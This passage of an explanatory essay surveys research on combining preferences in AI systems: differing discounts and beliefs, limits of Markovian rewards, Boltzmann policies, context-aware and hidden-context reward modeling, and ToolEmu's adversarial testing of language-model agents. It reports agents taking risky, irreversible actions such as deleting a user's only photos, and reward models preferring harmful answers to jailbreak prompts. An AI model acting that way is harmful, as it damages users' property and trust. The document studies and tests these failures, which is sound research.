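If the first planner ruled forever, she would get 3.200, so at η = 0.98 she gives up only 0.002, and her later selves eventually get the life they want. She loses so little because she discounts the distant future heavily. A more patient first planner would lose more. No axiom determines η, and setting it below 1 sacrifices some of the dynamic consistency that justified the changing weights.

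### The combined discount and differing beliefs

The proof of the remedy fixes only the ratio of the weights, not γΣ. Pitis mentions several ways to choose γΣ, such as taking the highest individual discount or making the weights add up to 1 at every step. The choice doesn't affect behavior in the basic scheme, because the agent divides the weights by γΣ and then multiplies the future by it. It does matter in historical discounting, since γΣ determines how large the old weights are when the agent mixes in the new ones. If the procrastinator's tastes stay the same and η is 0.98, the weight on play relative to work settles at about 0.04 when γΣ is 0.9 and about 0.23 when γΣ is 1. Pitis calls the choice a normative question and leaves it unanswered.

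Harsanyi's theorem also assumes that everyone assigns the same probabilities to events. Desai, Critch and Russell (2018) consider people whose probabilities differ in *Negotiable Reinforcement Learning for Pareto Optimal Sequential Decision-Making*. In their example, a robot divides a cake between Alice and Bob, who each value half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Alice is 90% sure that the cake will look red to the robot's sensors, and Bob is 90% sure that it will look green. Both would rather bet than share, because if Alice gets the whole cake when it looks red and Bob gets it when it looks green, each expects 27 instead of 20. Desai and colleagues prove that, in general, the robot must multiply each person's weight by the probability that this person gave to what the robot observed. The weights therefore shift over time toward people who predict well, whereas in Pitis's scheme they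 shift toward people who are more patient.

Pitis objects that such bets can leave everyone worse off if the robot knows more than the people it serves. If it knows that red and green are equally likely, then by its estimate each person will get 15 on average from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing. He would rather have the robot evaluate everyone's preferences with a single set of probabilities.

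He then asks whether there might also be an "objective" time preference that a robot could use for everyone. That would remove the impossibility, but it's hard to see what would make a discount correct. Observations can show that Alice was wrong about the color of the cake, but not that she is wrong to care more about this year than next. In Pitis's own 2019 argument, each agent's discounts also depend on its preferences.

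If a correct discount did exist, people's discounts could serve as estimates of it, and combining them would be a statistical problem. Pitis and Zhang (2020), in *Objective Social Choice*, study such problems, which they call "collective estimation" as opposed to "collective compromise". In their model, voters see different numbers of noisy samples of each option's true quality. The voting rule can use each voter's sample counts, but not the samples themselves. With two equally noisy options that each voter has sampled equally often, a vote's weight should grow with the square root of the voter's experience. They also simulated votes by 100 people on ten options with very noisy samples. Their approximate rule for full rankings fell short of the best option by 0.29 on average, compared with 0.33 for the Borda count, which gives an option one point for each option that a voter ranks below it.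 Their rule still did better than Borda after they replaced a third of the sample counts with random numbers. Unequal weights make sense here because some voters know more about the right answer, but Alice doesn't know more than Bob about how patient to be. Pitis and Zhang also warn that their approach may be inappropriate for national elections.

### Other limits of Markovian rewards

Each of Pitis's objectives has a Markovian reward on its own, and the problem arises only when the agent combines them. Abel, Dabney and colleagues (2021) show in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* that no Markovian reward can express certain single tasks. In one example, an agent on a grid may go in any direction as long as it always keeps to the same one. If always going left and always going up are both optimal, then both moves are optimal on every square, so an agent that switches between them does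 just as well. Abel and colleagues also drew random sets of acceptable policies in small environments, and in nearly every setting they tried, some of the sets were inexpressible. They give an efficient algorithm that finds a suitable reward or shows that none exists.

Skalse and Abate (2024), in *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, prove that when several objectives share one fixed discount, a single Markovian reward can reproduce a ranking of policies based on those objectives only if the ranking comes from a weighted sum. Except in trivial cases, this excludes ranking policies by how well the worst-off objective does. Pitis shows that a Markovian reward cannot reproduce even a weighted sum when the discounts differ. Skalse and Abate also prove that such a reward cannot express standard forms of risk aversion when the discount factor γ is at least 0.5, since whether a gamble is worth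 taking can depend on how much reward the agent has already collected. A designer can write a reward for an instruction such as "always be able to return to the start" in any given environment, but no single reward works in all environments.

Using several rewards at once can remove some of these limits. Shuwa Miura proves in *On the Expressivity of Multidimensional Markov Reward* (2023) that for any set of deterministic policies, some collection of Markovian rewards can pick out that set. This includes the set of four policies that each keep to one direction. The agent must then reach a threshold on each reward instead of maximizing a single total.

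### Agents that choose partly at random

The Boltzmann policy is a common model of agents that choose partly at random, such as language models. It takes each action with probability proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the action's value and β sets how strongly the agent favors better actions. Pitis extended his results to such agents in 2023, but only on practical grounds, and he wrote that a clear justification for these policies "would be of great value".

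Boltzmann policies seem to conflict with the independence axiom. Suppose an agent has one option, worth 10, and gains another, worth 9. At β = 1 it takes the worse option 27% of the time, so its average falls to 9.73. Under independence, the situation is worth this average, so the extra option makes the agent worse off. Many learning algorithms add a bonus for the policy's randomness, which here raises the value to 10.31, but the bonus violates independence.

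In 2026 Pitis resolved the conflict by applying independence only to gambles that the environment imposes on fixed plans, and using other axioms for the agent's own choices. Under those axioms, the ratio between the probabilities of two actions may depend only on the difference in their values, whatever else is available. How often the agent takes an action may depend only on how much value it would lose if that action were unavailable. Better actions must also be more likely, and improving an option must never lower the value of having the choice. He proves that with three or more actions, only a Boltzmann policy with exactly the usual bonus satisfies these axioms. The impossibility proof still works under the narrower independence axiom, because it needs only gambles between fixed plans.

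Pitis concedes that his theorem shifts the question to why anyone should accept the new axioms. The theorem assumes that having a choice is valuable, and it doesn't specify what β should be. The axioms also give bad results when options are similar. If a language model chooses among eleven equally good answers, ten of which paraphrase each other, a Boltzmann policy picks one of those ten 91% of the time. With only two options, many other formulas satisfy the condition on probability ratios, so the theorem doesn't justify using the Bradley-Terry formula for pairwise comparisons.

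## Preferences and instructions that leave out their context

Unlike a robot that serves Alice and Bob, a reward model usually has no information about whose preferences it is combining. If one judge imagines that a question came from a beginner and another imagines an expert, they may pick different answers, and the training data will contain two conflicting votes with no record of what each judge assumed.

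In *Improving Context-Aware Preference Modeling for Language Models*, Pitis, Xiao and colleagues (2024) cite evidence that annotators comparing the same answers agree only about 65% of the time, where coin flips would give 50%. They trace this disagreement to incomplete instructions and to differences between the people judging. They also borrow a distinction from the economist Amartya Sen, who called a value judgment "basic" if a person would stand by it in all conceivable circumstances, and "non-basic" otherwise. "The shorter answer is better" is non-basic for almost everyone, since most people would drop it if they learned that the reader has an exam tomorrow. So two judges can share all their basic values and still disagree because they fill in the missing facts differently.

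### Choosing a context and judging within it

Pitis and his coauthors split the judgment into two steps. The first is to choose a context, meaning whatever the prompt leaves out about the user, the purpose or the criteria. The second is to judge which answer is better in that context.

Suppose someone asks how vaccines work. Answer A is simple and answer B is technical. There is a 70% chance that the asker is a child, for whom A is better by 2 points, and a 30% chance that the asker is a medical student, for whom B is better by 3. On average, A is better by 0.7 × 2 − 0.3 × 3 = 0.5 points. Now suppose a model scores the answers correctly for both askers but assigns a probability of 40% to the child and 60% to the student. It calculates A's average advantage as 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 3 = −1.0 points and chooses B.

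In general, let p(z) be the true probability of context z and d(z) the true difference between the answers in that context, and let p̂(z) and d̂(z) be the model's estimates. The error in the average difference is then at most

Σ p̂(z) · |d(z) − d̂(z)| + Σ |p(z) − p̂(z)| · |d(z)|

The first sum is the prediction error, which comes from misjudging the answers within a context. The second is the context error, which comes from misjudging how likely each context is. The bound follows from adding and subtracting Σ p̂(z)d(z) and applying the triangle inequality. In the example, the prediction error is zero and the context error is 0.3 × 2 + 0.3 × 3 = 1.5, which equals the drop from 0.5 to −1.0.

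If the user states the context, the context error disappears and only the model's skill at judging within that context matters. People with different tastes should also agree more easily once the context is set. For example, someone who hates formal prose can still tell which of two letters is more formal. Pitis and colleagues therefore suggest that developers collect human supervision on contexts as well as on preferences.

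The average over contexts has the same form as Harsanyi's weighted sum, with each context's probability as its weight. It therefore also depends on how a point for the child compares with a point for the student.

### Why ordinary training follows the Borda count

When something affects the judges' choices but is missing from the model's input, standard reward model training produces scores that rank answers by their Borda count, rather than averaging the differences. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023) prove this in *Distributional Preference Learning*. An answer's Borda count here is the average probability that it wins against another answer.

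Training lowers the Bradley-Terry penalty until each answer's predicted win rate, averaged over its opponents, matches its actual win rate. A higher score always means a higher predicted win rate, so the scores must rank the answers by actual win rate. The proof assumes unlimited data, opponents drawn uniformly at random and a model that can give any answer any score. A small penalty on large scores guarantees that a solution exists without changing the ranking.

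If the odds stay at 70% and 30%, but A is better by 1 point for the child and worse by 4 for the student, B has the higher expected utility, because A's expected advantage is 0.7 × 1 − 0.3 × 4 = −0.5. But if judges in each context follow the Bradley-Terry formula, A wins 73% of the comparisons made with the child in mind and 2% of those made with the student in mind. Overall A wins about 52% of the time, so a reward model that isn't given the context scores A higher. Making A even worse for the student would barely change this, because A already loses nearly all of those comparisons.

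In an example by Siththaranjan and colleagues, a company trains a college admissions chatbot on its customers' feedback. Most customers have high incomes and would rather not read about the Pell Grant, a form of aid for low-income students. The chatbot learns to mention the grant less, which saves the majority a little reading but may keep poorer students from affording college.

The Borda count and expected utility give the same ranking when hidden context affects every answer's utility in the same random way. But Siththaranjan and colleagues construct a case in which most judges prefer the answer with the higher expected utility in every pair, and the trained ranking is still wrong. They prove that no deterministic method can always recover the expected-utility ranking from comparisons alone, even with unlimited data. They don't think the Borda count is always worse, since a rule that gives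 extreme preferences full weight can let a few people with such preferences decide the result. But the Borda count gives judges a reason to misreport their preferences, as voters sometimes have in elections that use it.

If a developer recorded the context of each comparison, they could estimate the difference in score between the two options in each context, then average those differences using an explicit probability for each context. The result might still not match expected utility, because Bradley-Terry scores reflect how much judges agree, not how much the choice matters.

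Hidden context also causes practical problems. In a well-known dataset from Anthropic, some judges chose the more helpful answer and others the less harmful one. Siththaranjan and colleagues trained reward models on it and tested them with jailbreaks, which are prompts meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. The model trained only on helpfulness preferred the harmful answer 52.4% of the time. The one trained only on harmlessness did so 3.7% of the time but was no better than chance at judging helpfulness. A model trained on the mixture preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. They then predicted a range of scores for each answer and used the low end, so that an answer the two groups would disagree about scored badly. This cut the rate to 13.4%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68.2% to 66.2%.

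### The preference-reversal dataset

The two-step method is only useful if a model can judge within a stated context. To test this, Pitis and colleagues built a synthetic dataset called Reasonable Preference Reversal (RPR). Each prompt has two answers and two contexts, and the better answer in one context is the worse one in the other. A model that ignores the context therefore can't beat 50%. The contexts are given as criteria, which specify what to look for, and as scenarios, from which the model has to infer it. *MiCRo* (2025), which reuses the data, reprints some of the criteria. One is for clear, easy-to-follow instructions for implementing a design, and another is for a detailed and technically accurate explanation.

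Pitis and his coauthors trained a reward model with 7 billion parameters on data of this kind. It chose correctly in 98.5% of the test cases with criteria and 96.2% of those with scenarios. GPT-4 Turbo, among the strongest models of the time, scored 90.1% and 74.8%. Existing models benefited from added context but didn't make full use of it. They largely ignored nonsense instructions and negative instructions, which suggests that they applied a fixed standard for good answers even when the prompt called for something else.

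A context can also describe a person. In another test, a language model inferred a user's profile from their past choices, and the context-aware reward model used the profile to predict new ones. Accuracy was 52.8% without a profile, 63.7% with a profile based on 2 choices and 76.2% with one based on 32.

The comparison with GPT-4 Turbo favors the smaller model, which was trained on examples from the same source as the test. Also, a language model wrote the contexts, which make one answer clearly right, whereas real users often have several half-formed criteria. On Chatbot Arena, a collection of votes by real users, adding a context raised accuracy only from 77.2% to 78.1%. Accuracy reached 90.9% when the context was written with knowledge of the human's choice, but such a context can give the answer away. The benefit of knowing what users had in mind could be anywhere between these two gains.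 The 2024 paper made good progress on the bound's prediction error and much less on its context error.

### Inferring the context since 2024

Later studies have mostly found the same gap. In *Personalized RewardBench*, Ma, Gao and colleagues (2026) collected 2,830 questions, each with one answer that meets the asker's personal criteria and one that avoids them. On those criteria, human raters scored the two kinds of answer about 4.9 and 1.5 out of 5 on average. Without any information about the user, the best reward model tested reached 75.94% accuracy in its best subject area. It could beat chance partly because personal criteria overlap with general quality, and the raters found the answers that avoided the criteria slightly less helpful and relevant. Adding the user's past questions to the input lowered accuracy. Having another model first turn those questions into explicit criteria restored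 it, and often raised it above the starting point. With the true criteria, accuracy was nearly perfect. So these models too could apply a context once it was spelled out, but had trouble inferring it from a person's history.

Reward models can also give too much weight to context. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) compares answers that use stored memories about a user with answers that don't. In 291 comparisons with a clear preference, people chose the memory-based answer 45.0% of the time. A reward model chose it 81.1% of the time when given the memories and 19.6% of the time without them. Adding the memories lowered the model's accuracy in predicting people's preferences from 58.8% to 52.9%.

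Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Using Context Is Not Enough*, tested whether reward models learn from which answers a user chose in the past. They gave the models a user's earlier choices, then swapped the labels "chosen" and "rejected" to describe a person with the opposite tastes. About 86% of the predictions that had been correct stayed the same. They then used each past choice to make a small adjustment to the model's weights. Swapping the labels then changed about 78% of the correct predictions, and on one dataset accuracy rose from 53.3% to 75.4%. The users were artificial and the models had only 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, so larger models may respond better to the labels without such adjustments.

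A person's choice between answers shows which one they preferred but not how strongly. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (2026) reports that yes-or-no choices alone don't give a model enough information to adapt to a new kind of user, and that adding the time each choice took makes up for this. People tend to decide faster when one option is much better, so response times contain some of the missing information about strength.

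It's also unclear how often a model needs to know about the user. *Personalized Alignment Revisited* (2026) notes that studies disagree about whether personalized methods beat ordinary ones. In *UXBench Pro* (2026), expressive users preferred tailored responses 62.8% of the time, compared with 38.1% for users who respond only lightly. Tailoring also helped less as the conversation revealed what the user wanted.

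Other researchers let people see and correct what a system has inferred. Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026), in *From Weights to Words*, had a language model list ten factors that matter in a type of choice, such as emotional depth and suspense for movies. In their experiments, 450 people judged moral dilemmas and 449 chose movies. A preference model limited to the ten named factors was more accurate than one limited to ten random directions, by 8.1 percentage points on dilemmas and 6.8 on movies. After each choice, some participants also saw what the model would infer from it. Letting them confirm or remove these inferences raised accuracy by 4.5 points on dilemmas but not at all on movies. Letting them adjust the inferences on a five-level scale raised it by 2.3 points on dilemmas and 2.6 on movies.

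Participants in the movie study who could only confirm or remove conclusions still preferred the resulting profile of their tastes and rated its predictions as more accurate. People recognizing themselves in a profile is therefore weak evidence that a system has understood them. Another advantage of an editable profile is that people can object to it.

A system can also ask users what they prefer. In *Learning Transferable Latent User Preferences for Human-Aligned Decision Making*, Hyk and Saisubramanian (2026) describe one that asks up to ten questions and writes the answers down as rules, such as always putting healthy food ahead of treats. On ambiguous kitchen requests, language models chose what the user wanted 82.6% of the time with the rules and 50.2% without them. On tidying a house, which involves many more objects and places to put them, the figures were 41.6% and 26.9%. The method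 assumes that preferences are fairly stable, and they leave more complex conditional preferences to future work. Those preferences include many of the cases that the preference-reversal dataset was made for.

### Testing agents on incomplete instructions

A chatbot that guesses the context wrong gives a disappointing answer, but an agent that can delete files or transfer money may do something it can't undo. Ruan, Dong and colleagues, including Pitis, studied this danger in *Identifying the Risks of LM Agents with an LM-Emulated Sandbox* (2023). The users in their tests mean no harm, but their instructions leave out details or safety limits that a careful assistant would ask about or respect.

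Testing an agent normally means building every tool it might use and setting up each situation by hand. In ToolEmu, a system by Ruan and colleagues, GPT-4 stands in for the tools. It receives a description of each tool, the agent's latest action and everything that has happened so far, and writes a plausible result, so the tests don't affect real files or money. An adversarial version of the emulator is also given what the instruction leaves out and what could go wrong, and sets up situations in which a careless agent is likely to fail. For example, if a user asks an agent to free up disk space, the emulator could place the only copy of some family photos among the old files.

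Afterwards, GPT-4 with a different prompt checks the whole record for risky actions and rates the agent's safety from 0 to 3 according to how likely and how severe the harm is. Another evaluator rates how well the agent did what the user wanted within safe limits, because an agent that never did anything would otherwise look ideal.

The benchmark has 144 test cases and 36 sets of tools, including banking, email and a computer terminal. GPT-4 drafted the cases, and the researchers filtered and edited them. Each case lists what the instruction omits, which harms might follow and what a good agent should achieve.

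Language models both emulate the tools and judge the results, so a reported failure could be an artifact of either step. Human annotators checked a sample and judged that 68.8% of the failures found with the adversarial emulator were realistic and genuine. The figure for the ordinary emulator was 72.5%, but it exposed fewer genuine failures. The safety evaluator agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with one another. Ruan and colleagues also tried to reproduce seven severe failures on a real computer terminal and succeeded with six. Setting up the real versions took them eight hours, compared with less than 15 minutes in the emulator.

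The automatic evaluator judged that an agent based on GPT-4 failed in 39.4% of the cases. When the researchers added explicit safety requirements to its prompt, the rate fell to 23.9%, the lowest of any agent they tested, and the agent became more helpful. These figures are for 2023 models on cases chosen to be risky, so they don't show how often agents fail in ordinary use, and about three in ten of the reported failures may not be real. But the drop suggests that the agent could often avoid the harm but had not been clearly told to.

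Pitis also worked on finding better prompts automatically. In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) had a language model propose many possible instructions for a task and kept the one that produced the best results. These instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 tasks in one set and on 17 of 21 in another. In *Boosted Prompt Ensembles for Large Language Models*, Pitis, Zhang and colleagues (2023) built a series of prompts containing worked examples, drew each prompt's examples from problems on which the previous prompts gave uncertain answers, and combined the results. On several sets of problems, including grade-school mathematics, this worked better than using a single prompt repeatedly. Both methods help when there is a right answer to aim for, but they can't discover preferences that a user left out, such as wanting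 to keep the photos when asking for more disk space.
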